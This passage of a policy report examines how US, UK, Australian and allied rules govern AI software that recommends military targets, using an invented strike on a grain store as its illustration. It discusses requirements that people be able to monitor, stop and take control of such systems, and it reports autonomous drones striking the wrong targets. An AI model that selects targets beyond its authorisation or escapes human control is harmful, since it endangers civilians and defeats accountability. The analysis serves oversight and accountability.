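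AI may have had nothing to do with al-Rawi's death. If a program correctly identified the car as a target, the error was failing to notice the person beside it. Some basic facts are also less certain than the headline suggests. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* archive records that the military admitted killing two civilians that day but did not say whether they died in Iraq or Syria. Most sources said al-Rawi belonged to no armed group, but one listed him among a militia's "martyrs".

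The state's responsibility does not depend on whether staff used AI. Airwars reports that the US military accepted that it had unintentionally killed al-Rawi, and his family says it received no compensation from the military. The missing information matters more for individual responsibility, because to judge an analyst fairly, an investigator would need to know whether a program suggested the car, what confidence level it gave, and what else the analyst saw. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the technology used to select the target.

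Tracking the use of AI is feasible. In 2025 the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs much of Project Maven, said the agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard label for intelligence products made with AI. Such a label would help an investigator only if staff copied it into the file for each strike. Bo also mentions tamper-resistant logs of decisions.

### What the inspector general found

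In May 2026 the DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, reported on the department's programme to prevent and respond to civilian harm. The programme began in 2022 with a plan of 133 actions under 11 objectives. The department had made real progress by February 2025 but had not fully achieved any of the objectives by the deadline that September. Slow hiring and weak oversight had caused delays even before officials proposed to cut the programme. Then staff left or moved to other jobs, the steering committee stopped meeting, and the Army stopped paying for a database meant to collect reports of civilian harm in a standard form. Restoring the money would not have been enough on its own, because users had found the database unusable in tests.

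According to The Intercept (2026), the top US commander in the Iran war said on the day the report came out that the military had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The abandoned database could have helped corroborate them.

The inspector general concluded that the department "may not comply" with a civilian-harm policy that federal law requires. An analysis in Just Security describes the department as violating both its own policy and the law. A former head of harm assessments at the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre called the report a "whitewash" for playing down the damage, according to The Intercept. The Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, replied that the department was complying because it had appointed the senior official the law requires and the centre still had full-time staff. He rejected the recommendation to draw up a compliance plan.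 In July, ten Democratic lawmakers wrote to Hegseth that the cuts had left the Pentagon unable to meet its legal duties, The Intercept reported.

The inspector general was evaluating the whole programme, not AI, but two of the findings apply to decision support. The first is that the Joint Staff had not set common levels of confidence for confirming a target's identity. The Joint Staff objected that the plan had asked it only to standardise terms in doctrine. Either way, a score of 0.93 could be enough to approve a target at one headquarters but too low at another, and an investigator would have no common standard for judging the analyst who accepted it.

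The Joint Staff had also not set minimum standards for assessing civilian harm, such as a list of questions to answer and sources to consult. An officer assessing the strike on the grain store could confirm the eleven deaths and close the assessment without asking who or what had nominated the building as a target.

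## How the United States is setting its rules

US rules on whether anyone must test software that nominates targets, or record which targets it nominates, are changing quickly. Since 2024, the White House, the Pentagon, Congress and AI companies have all tried to set terms for military AI. They have argued mostly about weapons that fire by themselves, so it takes care to work out what their terms require of software that leaves the final decision to a person.

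### The 2024 rules on uses beyond weapons

President Joe Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024, and the White House issued an accompanying framework for AI in the national security agencies. The framework classified AI by how agencies used it, so software could fall under the strictest rules without being part of a weapon. It prohibited some uses and labeled others high-impact, which agencies could pursue only with extra safeguards.

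Three of the prohibitions concerned work that informs a decision to use force:

- Agencies could not use AI to estimate civilian harm before a lethal attack unless they had tested it rigorously and trained staff took responsibility for the estimate.
- They could not circulate intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without warning readers of that fact.
- They could not remove the human from steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

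The first rule would have covered the program that scored likely harm to homes around warehouse 14 in the invented campaign, even though an officer approved the strike and a pilot carried it out. The second might have applied to the false report about the Chinese ship's cargo in spring 2026, when the framework was formally still in force. If the finding rested solely on the chatbot's output, the report should have carried a warning, and apparently it did not. The government's labelling rule was sensible, but either it did not cover that report or the people who wrote and circulated the report did not follow it.

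A use counted as high-impact if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks, including risks to human rights or safety. A program whose score was the main reason for bombing a building would plausibly have qualified. The agency would then have had to assess the risks, test the program in realistic conditions, train its operators and keep people overseeing it. An officer's approval would not have excused the agency from the other safeguards. Agencies could still avoid the safeguards, because they classified their own uses and their chief AI officers could grant waivers. But the framework did not contain the exemption in the form found in the weapons directive.

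### "Any lawful use"

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to Liang (2026), *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. No US law bans autonomous weapons as a class, so a company that accepted this term could no longer forbid the military to put its model in one. The company also could not forbid the military to use the model to list targets.

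The order did not distinguish between systems that fire a weapon themselves and systems that leave the firing to a person. It removed private rules, leaving the law and the department's own policy to govern both. That policy set few requirements for decision-support software, because the directive on autonomous weapons did not cover it and the general AI principles did not name anyone who had to sign off.

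The Pentagon was also revising its targeting doctrine, the official procedures for choosing what to attack. The new version, approved in April, has a chapter on the future of targeting that predicts fast-moving wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV. It warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI, but does not supply them. The Joint Staff has not published the document, and the latest public edition dates from 2018, so outsiders cannot check what the doctrine now requires of an officer who receives a target from a program.

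### The memorandum that replaced the 2024 rules

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded the 2024 memorandum and its associated guidance. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, accused the administration of paying lip service to constitutional rights.

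The memorandum's standards apply to AI that doesn't fire a weapon, such as a program that ranks buildings, as well as to armed drones. All AI that the national security agencies adopt must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and must operate within the law. *Controllable* means that people can monitor how a system operates and what results it produces, and take corrective action. Agencies must also test and validate their systems rigorously.

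But the new standards are much more general than the old ones. The memorandum forbids agencies to use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unauthorised surveillance. It does not list forbidden military uses or provide a test for which uses need extra checks. Under the 2024 framework, a lawyer could have asked who was responsible for the civilian-harm estimate at warehouse 14 and whether that person had the right training. A lawyer relying on the memorandum alone could ask whether the program was reliable and controllable enough, but the memorandum gives no figure or procedure for deciding that.

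Trump left the details to later documents. The defence secretary had 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and must now review it every year. Other officials had the same deadline for a policy on governing AI in national security systems, and 120 days to submit standard methods for testing them. A classified annex was also due, so the public may never see some of the rules.

The governance policy could matter more for decision support than the weapons directive. Under the memorandum, the policy should stay as close as appropriate to the White House budget office's guidance for civilian agencies. That guidance, like the 2024 framework, classifies AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. If the policy keeps this test, a program that nominates people for attack could come under strict rules again,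 regardless of who approves the attack. It is unclear whether officials have issued the policy.

### A directive waiting for its update

The update to Directive 3000.09 was still pending in late July, according to Tan. No public text had appeared by early December, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 directive is the latest public version.

Before the president ordered a new version of the directive, officials had already agreed that one was needed. At a Senate hearing in May, Senator Joni Ernst pointed out that the budget request for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had risen from $225 million to about $55 billion. She said the military was joining AI-driven targeting to autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, replied that it "absolutely needs updating" (The Cipher Brief,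 *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*).

Michael's examples were a system that hunts for sea mines in the Strait of Hormuz and an interceptor in space that would hit a hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch. Both are good reasons to revise rules on autonomy, but they have little to do with a program that nominates buildings as targets. Michael also mentioned lessons from the war with Iran but did not specify them in that answer. A rewrite based on his examples could make it easier to field fast defensive weapons without changing how the rules treat the software that prepared the strikes on Iran.

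Senator Ruben Gallego asked about that software in a letter to Hegseth a week after the memorandum (Gallego, 2026). He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems", and which staff were responsible for reducing the risks such systems pose to civilians. He argued that a serious accident could cost the United States access to bases and airspace in allied countries, and that an enemy might deliberately provoke one by manipulating a hastily fielded system. Careful testing therefore serves military as well as humanitarian interests.

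The Pentagon's public replies have emphasised that a human fires the weapon. A defence official told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities. That may describe American practice, since Tan found no reports of the United States fielding fully autonomous offensive weapons. But the directive does not require it, because an autonomous weapon can pass the senior review or fall under an exception. The official added that responsibility lies with the operator and the chain of command, not the software. That is true in law but does not explain how the operator is supposed to know when the software is wrong.

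Outside experts have suggested how a new directive could handle decision support. Tan notes that the current terms do not clearly cover AI agents that plan operations and propose courses of action, and asks the Pentagon to place them in a category. She also asks it to settle how the rules apply when a target group changes after a commander selects it. For example, a brigade might launch a swarm of drones at a tank formation 20 minutes after a reconnaissance aircraft spots it, and the tanks might scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is doubtful that they are still attacking the group the commander selected.

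Writing for CSIS, Bondar and Mande argue that the directive should treat targeting software as a weapon system, and they cite the new memorandum in support. They point out that it describes AI as a layered "technology stack", places accountability at every level of command, and requires AI systems themselves to be controllable, not just munitions. The point about controllability is their strongest, because that requirement applies to all AI the agencies adopt. The point about the "technology stack" is weaker, because the memorandum uses the phrase when it discusses security and intelligence about foreign AI, and nothing in it says that the weapons directive has to cover every layer.

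### Where the AI companies drew the line

Suppliers can set limits that the government does not. Anthropic had provided Claude to the military for work such as intelligence analysis and planning. Its terms ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance inside the United States. When the Pentagon asked to remove those safeguards from the contract, Anthropic refused, and in February and March 2026 the department took what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions against it. Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers through which an enemy might sabotage or spy on military systems.

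Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly on grounds of reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said current models were not dependable enough to run weapons with no human involved. He did not rule such weapons out for good and offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. On surveillance, he argued that AI could assemble scattered, individually harmless data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that the law had not caught up.

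The Pentagon held that the law and an elected government, not a vendor, should decide how the armed forces use a tool. The June memorandum requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, prevent its use, or materially alter it without the government's approval. The worry behind this requirement is reasonable, because a commander can't plan an operation around software that the supplier might withdraw halfway through. But it applies much more strongly to a hidden off-switch than to a limit both sides agreed on in advance, which the commander can plan around.

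A supplier often knows best where its model fails, and a contract is one of the few ways to make a customer take those failures into account. But nobody elected the supplier, and it can drop the limits it sets at any time.

Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, and in April an appeals court in Washington left a separate supply-chain designation in effect while it considered the case. The court dispute was over whether the government could punish the company in this way, so even a final victory for Anthropic would not oblige the Pentagon to buy Claude on the company's terms.

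OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February. It accepted all lawful uses, but its published terms barred the military from using OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law or department policy requires human control. OpenAI also limited the deployment to the cloud, so its models run on remote servers, not on the weapons. The company reasoned that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board.

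Restricting the software to cloud servers makes sense as a safeguard against its use in a drone that has to keep working when an enemy jams its radio link. The restriction does nothing about target lists, because software that ranks buildings for a headquarters can run on a remote server. It also wouldn't necessarily stop a cloud program from assigning targets to forty drones, as long as their links held. The contractual ban also depends on what department policy requires. OpenAI said its contract referred to the policies in force when it signed, which would protect it against a later, looser directive. But the 2023 directive does not require a person to select every target, so the ban was narrower than it may have sounded.

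The two companies' limits on weapons therefore depend heavily on who makes the final decision, like the rules they were meant to supplement. Officers could use Claude during the Iran war, reportedly to summarise documents or rank targets, without breaking Anthropic's limits, because people approved the strikes. But the reliability argument also applies to models that only advise. If a model is not reliable enough to choose and attack a target by itself, its suggestions are safe to use only if the people who receive them can find its mistakes.

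Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance has no exception for cases where a human makes the final decision. Compiling files on millions of Americans is mass surveillance even if an analyst reads each file and decides what to do with it. The company could have set a similar limit on targeting, for instance by forbidding the military to use Claude to nominate people for attack without an agreed test of its error rate. That would have cost Anthropic more business and would probably have been just as hard to enforce.

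Contracts are now an even less promising way to set such limits. Under the June memorandum, agencies must terminate contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) pointed out this clause to its clients. A supplier that wants to restrict how the military chooses its targets must weigh the risk of losing its other government work too.

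### The Senate's bill

Congress could write rules that a defence secretary can't change alone. It usually sets policy for the armed forces through the annual defence authorisation bill. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put a framework for autonomous weapons and military AI into its version of the bill for fiscal year 2027. Liang reports that the framework mostly follows a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted, and also takes substantial parts from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly.

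The committee's text would keep the standard of appropriate levels of human judgment and add requirements meant to make it more specific. Commanders and operators would have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". To make that possible, systems would have to let people supervise them, intervene or stop them, and take manual control if something failed. They would also have to record the data and logic used to select targets. A central repository would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

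The text bans the use of AI or autonomous technology for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It doesn't ban the use of AI to choose nuclear targets, although Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed such a ban in a separate bill. Even for nuclear weapons, the committee regulated the final decision more strictly than the advice that leads to it. A president with ten minutes to respond to an apparent attack would still have to decide personally, but might be choosing from options that a program had prepared.

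The framework may cover decision support under some duties but not others. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the bill would write into law the review process "for autonomous weapons and AI". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation says in Rocco's *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* that the bill requires the Pentagon to review and verify different AI models. Both descriptions suggest a scope beyond weapons. But one of the bill's main bans, quoted in Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), concerns using AI to apply lethal force without appropriate human judgment, and a program that only recommends a strike does not apply force.

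Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), covers decision support but regulates it less strictly than weapons. Its general duties apply to any autonomous weapon "or artificial intelligence capability" that the department develops, buys or operates. This clearly includes the program that ranked the valley's four hundred buildings. The program would have to give its operators enough information about its logic to oversee it, and keep records of the target data and of what the operators did. But these duties apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and several refer to supervising a "weapon system", which is awkward to apply to a list on a screen.

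The strictest requirement in Kelly's bill would apply only to weapons. Before the military could field a weapon that selects and engages targets without human supervision, independent testers would have to try to jam, deceive and manipulate it, and the Pentagon's director of operational testing would then have to certify it. The weapon would need retesting after any significant software update. The depot-finding program could enter service without that certificate, and this part of the bill would not require retesting if a supplier retrained it.

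Two smaller provisions could do more for decision support than the certificate. One would let operators report doubts about a system's reliability or controls without fear of reprisal, which might help an analyst who has ninety nominations to clear in an hour. The other would require the department to record cases in which an AI capability selected a target against the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, "regardless of whether engagement was ultimately executed". The program's mistake would be recorded even if an officer recognised that warehouse 14 was a grain store and rejected the target.

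Such a record would help developers find faults like the confusion at harvest time. It would leave out the mistakes nobody noticed, so the department would still need planted test cases or investigations after strikes to learn how well officers catch errors.

The testing office would also need enough staff. Under the committee's text, the director of operational testing must ensure that covered systems work in realistic conditions, against enemies who adapt. Liang notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds.

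Senator Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* (2026), another Senate proposal, would widen the definition of an autonomous weapon. It covers weapon systems that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human involvement, whereas the directive uses "select and engage". A weapon would therefore qualify if it could do any one of these things by itself. The definition could also include a lot of old equipment, since an ordinary homing missile engages its target without further intervention once a pilot has fired it. It is still limited to weapon systems, so separate software at headquarters could remain outside it, although the bill also defines a class of covered AI capabilities.

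### The House text covers more and specifies less

The House's version is shorter but deals with decision support more explicitly. In May, a subcommittee drafted a section of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* that tells the Pentagon to update its policies on autonomous weapons and on AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force. These include systems for operational planning, target development, choosing weapons and recommending engagements, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

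The House wording covers programs that materially influence a decision to use force, regardless of who fires the weapon. The new policy would therefore have to address the program that influenced the decision to strike warehouse 14, even though an officer approves the strike. It would probably not cover a program that predicts when trucks need new brakes.

Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". He said that planners used to ask software for a way to hit one target, and now ask it to decide how to attack a whole set of targets and with what. In a conventional staff, many planners with different expertise check one another's work. A program may consider the same factors, but it is almost impossible to see how it weighed them. Bill Bender, a retired general and former chief information officer of the Air Force, also thinks Congress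 should oversee the use of AI in planning, but worries that lawmakers will be too slow to loosen restrictions as the software improves.

The draft leaves most of the choices to the Pentagon. The department would have to set requirements for approval, testing, human involvement and auditing according to a system's risks and the consequences of its use. It would also decide what counts as high risk. The draft repeatedly calls for requirements that are "operationally responsive" and for quick ways to return a system to service after a change in its software or data. The department would not have to halt any activity while it wrote the new policy.

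| | Kelly's bill | Senate committee's bill | House subcommittee's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI that only recommends a strike** | Covered by the general duties | Probably covered by some duties | Expressly covered |
| **Approval before use** | Certificate needed only for unsupervised autonomous weapons | Puts the existing review process into law | Pentagon sets requirements according to risk |
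| **Records of how a target was chosen** | Data, logic and operators' actions | Data and logic | Pentagon sets requirements for auditing and tracing |
| **Reports of failures** | Central repository, including targets nobody attacked | Central repository, including near misses | Separate programme for AI incidents and weaknesses |
| **Reports to Congress** | Twice a year on autonomous weapons, with briefings on incidents | Not compared here | Twice a year until the end of 2032, including which uses the Pentagon approved or restricted |

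If the Pentagon wanted light rules, it could satisfy the House draft with a policy that classes target nomination as low-risk because a human approves every target. This would in effect restore the exemption. Congress would at least learn from the twice-yearly reports which systems and uses the department had reviewed, and whether it had approved, restricted or suspended them. Committee members could then ask why a program that nominated a thousand targets was treated the same as one that schedules convoys.

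A law could fairly easily combine the best features of the two chambers' texts, taking its scope from the House and its requirements for records, intervention and near-miss reports from the Senate. The negotiators may not want that, because each chamber may see its own text as the compromise. Scope is also easy to concede if the duties that come with it are vague.

### Where the bill stands

The House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, as MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports. Eight days earlier, a Senate vote to begin debate had failed 50 to 46, short of the 60 needed. The dispute had little to do with AI. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, cited Trump's military actions involving Iran and the size of the budget.

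In late October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include strong limits in the bill. As of early December, neither chamber's AI provisions appear to have become law. If Congress does not finish the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the next Congress will have to start over with a new bill.

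The Pentagon is meanwhile building the organisation that would use many of these systems. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth announced the command in September, and that a memo of 30 November schedules its first operations for 1 October 2027. Such a command needs authority from Congress, which the Senate committee's bill would help to provide. But the officials in charge wrote that if Congress does not pass legislation, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

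## How other states and the UN treat decision support

Britain and Australia have policies that apply to military AI whether or not it fires a weapon. Neither country exempts software just because a person approves the strike. International talks have concentrated on autonomous weapons, and a separate UN process that can deal with targeting software began only in December 2024.

### Britain's rules for AI that gives advice

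The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, applies to every defence project that includes AI. Its examples of software in scope include programs that recognise objects in surveillance images, decision-support tools that develop courses of action, and even a personnel program built on a language model. It excludes search engines, predictive text, and ordinary office tools whose output carries little risk. JSP 936 would clearly cover the program that ranked the valley's four hundred buildings, even though an officer approves each strike.

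The directive gives a reason for including software that only informs people. The software's output is usually not physical, so its mistakes can be harder to spot than a robot's. A language model, for instance, may give a false answer that sounds credible and leads an operator to a poor decision.

JSP 936 uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended ones. Several of its provisions would apply to the strike on warehouse 14:

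- Staff **must** label every system in scope that contains AI, and every document or image that AI helped to produce.
- Project teams **must** set performance targets for the conditions in which they will use the AI, and show that it meets them with a degree of confidence that matches the risk.
- If AI gives an operator advice, teams **should** identify other sources of information and where those came from, so that they understand how much the AI may influence the operator.
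- Teams **should** include that influence in their analysis of the whole system's risks.

The labelling rule would have applied to a report like the one about the Chinese ship, because an intelligence report that can lead to a ship being boarded is not low-risk office work. The third provision, which is only a recommendation, would be the most useful to the officer reviewing warehouse 14, because a register of grain stores is the kind of separate source that could expose the program's mistake.

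Officials must also give each use of AI a risk rating, which determines who approves it. Critical and severe risks go to the ministry's second permanent secretary, one of its most senior civil servants, or in exceptional cases to ministers. Major risks go to a defence-wide body, and individual commands can handle the rest. A program that nominates targets could therefore need approval from the top of the ministry, even if it never controls a weapon.

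The way officials calculate the rating could weaken this protection. They rate the *residual* risk, which is the risk that remains if the safeguards are "in place and working as intended". If they count the officer's approval as a safeguard and assume a careful review when the real one is hurried, they will expect far fewer wrong strikes than the program causes. The program could then get a lower rating, and so a more junior approver, based on an untested assumption. The ministry could avoid this by requiring teams to measure how often officers catch errors before counting their approval as a safeguard.

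JSP 936 also gives special attention to AI "in kinetic effects", meaning the use of physical force. That clearly covers a drone that chooses its own targets but may not cover a program that proposes targets to an officer, so the British rules still partly distinguish between advising and firing.

Outsiders cannot check how officials apply the ratings. The toolkit for assessing ethical risks is in the second part of JSP 936, which is not available to the general public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page for a discussion tool made with the ministry's research laboratory. A cover note in the published part describes the directive as in many ways an "ideal end state". Teams that cannot yet meet a requirement are supposed to understand the risk and plan how to comply later.

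Britain is buying a lot of targeting software. *The Defence Investment Plan*, which the ministry published in June 2026, allocates £1.8 billion over four years to a "Digital Targeting Web" connecting sensors, decision-makers and weapons. A new task force is supposed to deliver AI for planning and intelligence analysis in sprints of six to nine months. British forces have tried out a targeting system called ASGARD in Estonia, and its backers presented it as cutting the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes, according to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026).

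The investment plan promises new policy frameworks for dependable and responsible AI. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) urges the government to make testing mandatory and to be open about how it puts military AI into use. The ministry's own directive, JSP 936, already makes some testing compulsory, but the ministry can rewrite it, and teams may tailor requirements they cannot meet.

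### A minister's remarks about removing the human

In late May 2026, Al Carns, Britain's armed forces minister, appeared to question the country's commitment to human control. He told the Financial Times, in an interview for *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*, that there must be a human in the loop, but that Britain must be able to "take the human out of the loop when required" because its adversaries would not care about having one. He also insisted that his views fitted current policy, and said of the rules on autonomous weapons, "we'll stick to them". Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), a short summary published a few days later, quoted the line about adversaries but not that assurance.

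Britain's 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, which does not necessarily mean that a person picks each target. The Financial Times, which quotes the policy, described the existing constraint more strictly, as a requirement that humans always choose the targets. The newspaper also cites experts, including Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, who say that no specific British commitment explicitly bans removing people from targeting decisions.

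Carns may therefore have been right that his position was consistent with the policy. In its 2024 *Input to UN Secretary-General's Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, Britain said that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. But it defined these as weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement, or outside human responsibility and accountability. Under that definition, a missile that finds its own target might not count if a commander had decided where and when to launch it.

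The interview was about weapons, so the minister did not announce any change for decision support. Another defence minister, Luke Pollard, had addressed decision support in February, in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2026). He said that AI could improve several stages of targeting, and that using it did not reduce the need for "robust human judgement".

If Britain started allowing some weapons to choose targets without an officer's approval, JSP 936 would still apply to the software that identifies those targets. Removing the officer would probably raise the risk rating, but the duties to test and label the software would already apply. This is an advantage of rules that don't depend on whether a person or a machine fires the weapon.

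### Australia's accountable officers

The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, published in March 2026, also covers all AI, for "both warfighting and enabling functions". It applies from the first research on a system until the department retires it. The department must use AI lawfully, follow a set of ethical principles and apply controls in proportion to the risk. The policy covers both a program that schedules truck repairs and one that nominates people for attack, but the second should face much stricter controls.

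The most distinctive part of the policy is the *Accountable Officer*, an identifiable official who answers for an AI capability at its current stage. When the capability moves from purchase into service, for example, a new officer takes over and the department must document the transfer. The outgoing officer must first record the system's risks and limitations and explain them to the successor.

This rule could have made a difference in the imagined strike on the grain store, because each new Accountable Officer should receive the developers' warning about harvest time along with the program. The warning might still not reach the commander who sets a pace of ninety nominations an hour, because the Accountable Officer could be responsible for the equipment rather than the attack. The policy reduces this risk by requiring the Accountable Officer to make sure users are trained.

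The Accountable Officer also chooses how people will control the system, with options ranging from direct human oversight to machines working with other machines. The policy does not set a minimum review time, an acceptable error rate or the evidence a commander needs before accepting a machine's recommendation.

The policy therefore gives little practical help to an Australian Army officer who has ninety seconds to decide whether to act on a machine's recommendation. The article in The Cove that describes such a decision proposes that the defence department publish a grid of procedures. Each procedure would depend on the phase of targeting, how quickly the force must act, and whether the AI supports a decision, recommends a strike, or recommends and carries it out. The department could then set strict rules for recommendations without applying them to every map or intelligence summary.

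The policy is narrower on weapon reviews. It acknowledges that Article 36 covers means and methods of warfare as well as weapons, but specifically instructs staff to seek advice on a review when they study, develop or acquire AI "in a weapon system". Staff buying separate software that nominates targets could conclude they don't need advice, although Buchan considers such software a means of warfare. The policy's general duty to consider legal obligations might lead them to seek it anyway, but adding "or AI used to select targets" would be more reliable.

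### NATO's shared principles

In 2021, NATO members agreed on principles for the responsible use of AI as part of a strategy that the alliance revised in 2024. The principles include explainability and traceability, reliability, governability and bias mitigation (Persi Paoli and Afina, 2025, *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*). Another principle, quoted in The Cove, calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility.

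These principles cover AI in general, including decision support. They are ethical commitments, not law, and are too broad to settle how an officer should review a target list. Two allies could both claim to follow them even if one tested its reviewers with planted errors and the other trusted its officers to notice mistakes.

Persi Paoli and Afina argue that armed forces have to build such principles into tools such as doctrine, operating procedures and purchasing contracts. A defence ministry could refuse to buy a targeting program unless the supplier tested it for bias and for resistance to enemy deception. Such conditions can be introduced much faster than a treaty, but only in countries willing to impose them. Persi Paoli and Afina note that these internal rules vary between states and converge only as far as convergence brings a military advantage.

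Differences between allies' rules matter because allies share software and intelligence. According to The Cove, when Australian commanders work with a partner, they in practice follow whatever standard the partner has built into its targeting tool. A country with careful rules may therefore rely on a program that another country tested less thoroughly, unless it also applies those rules to borrowed systems.

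### What China, Russia, Israel and Ukraine disclose

Outsiders know much more about the AI that these four countries use or develop than about the rules their armed forces follow. None of the four appears to have published a detailed policy for military decision support comparable to JSP 936. They may have strict internal rules, but outsiders cannot check whether these apply to all targeting software or only to weapons that fire by themselves.

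**Israel** has disclosed the most about how people are supposed to use its targeting software, mainly in response to criticism. The Cove reports that the military described its systems as "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it". The military's directives make the analyst responsible for checking each target. Without the directives themselves, it is impossible to tell whether anyone also had to measure the software's error rate under the conditions of a particular war, or limit how many targets an analyst reviewed per hour.

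**Russia** has fielded many small programs for particular tasks instead of one large command system, according to *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student report commissioned by the UN's disarmament research institute. A program called Glaz works out a target's coordinates from drone video, and another called Groza calculates the range and aim for artillery. People can use both to prepare an attack without giving either control of a weapon. By 2025 Russia was also collecting large amounts of video, strike results and records of individual operators' performance, which can be used to improve such tools. Russia also has weapons that are more autonomous. War on the Rocks reports that a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly the first documented deaths of this kind in Ukraine.

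**China** has tested ways to coordinate swarms of drones and ground robots, and a state-owned company has shown an autonomous combat vehicle that uses a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to a Brookings report cited by Grantland and colleagues, outsiders cannot judge with high confidence how mature China's military AI is or which autonomous weapons it has fielded. In November 2024, President Xi Jinping and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Grantland and colleagues describe this as an agreement about autonomous weapons, which is too broad. The statement concerned the final decision and set no rules for software that warns of an attack or recommends a response.

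**Ukraine** uses the Saker Scout drone, which can find and strike infantry and 47 preset categories of military equipment, the Financial Times reports. On 7 May 2026, two Ukrainian drones accidentally hit an oil facility in Latvia. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials said one theory in the Latvian military was that the drones had locked on to the wrong facility by themselves, possibly because of Russian jamming.

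Ukraine's battlefield data may also shape how other countries' software chooses targets. In August 2026, Britain gained access to a Ukrainian AI laboratory to train its own military systems on combat data, according to War on the Rocks. Human Rights Watch cautions that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another. A program that has learned to find Russian trucks in Ukrainian fields may do badly in a desert town. JSP 936 would cover this problem even if a soldier always fired the weapon, because it requires British teams to define where they will use a program and show how well it performs there.

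### The treaty talks on autonomous weapons

Countries discuss military AI at the UN in two main settings. The older talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and concern lethal autonomous weapons. At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, the treaty's members gave their group of governmental experts two more years to develop an international instrument. The group will also recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol.

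The result was a compromise between governments and organisations that wanted quite different things:

- **UN Secretary-General António Guterres** had sought a legally binding instrument by the end of 2026.
- **The ICRC** wanted a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. It regretted that the conference did not agree on one.
- **A large majority of states** wanted negotiations. In October, 163 of them backed a resolution calling for an instrument in the General Assembly committee that deals with disarmament, according to Anews.
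- **France, Germany and 40 other states** had declared in September 2025 that the experts' draft was ready to negotiate. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, from a British campaign group, criticised the UK for not joining them. Australia did not join either.
- **Britain** had previously considered existing law sufficient. It joined the consensus in November, and Pollard said afterwards that people must be involved when armed forces use weapons that detect, select and engage targets, as UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document* reports.

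Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The conference decides by consensus, so a small group of states can block a result that almost everyone else wants. The same rule will apply to any instrument the experts propose.

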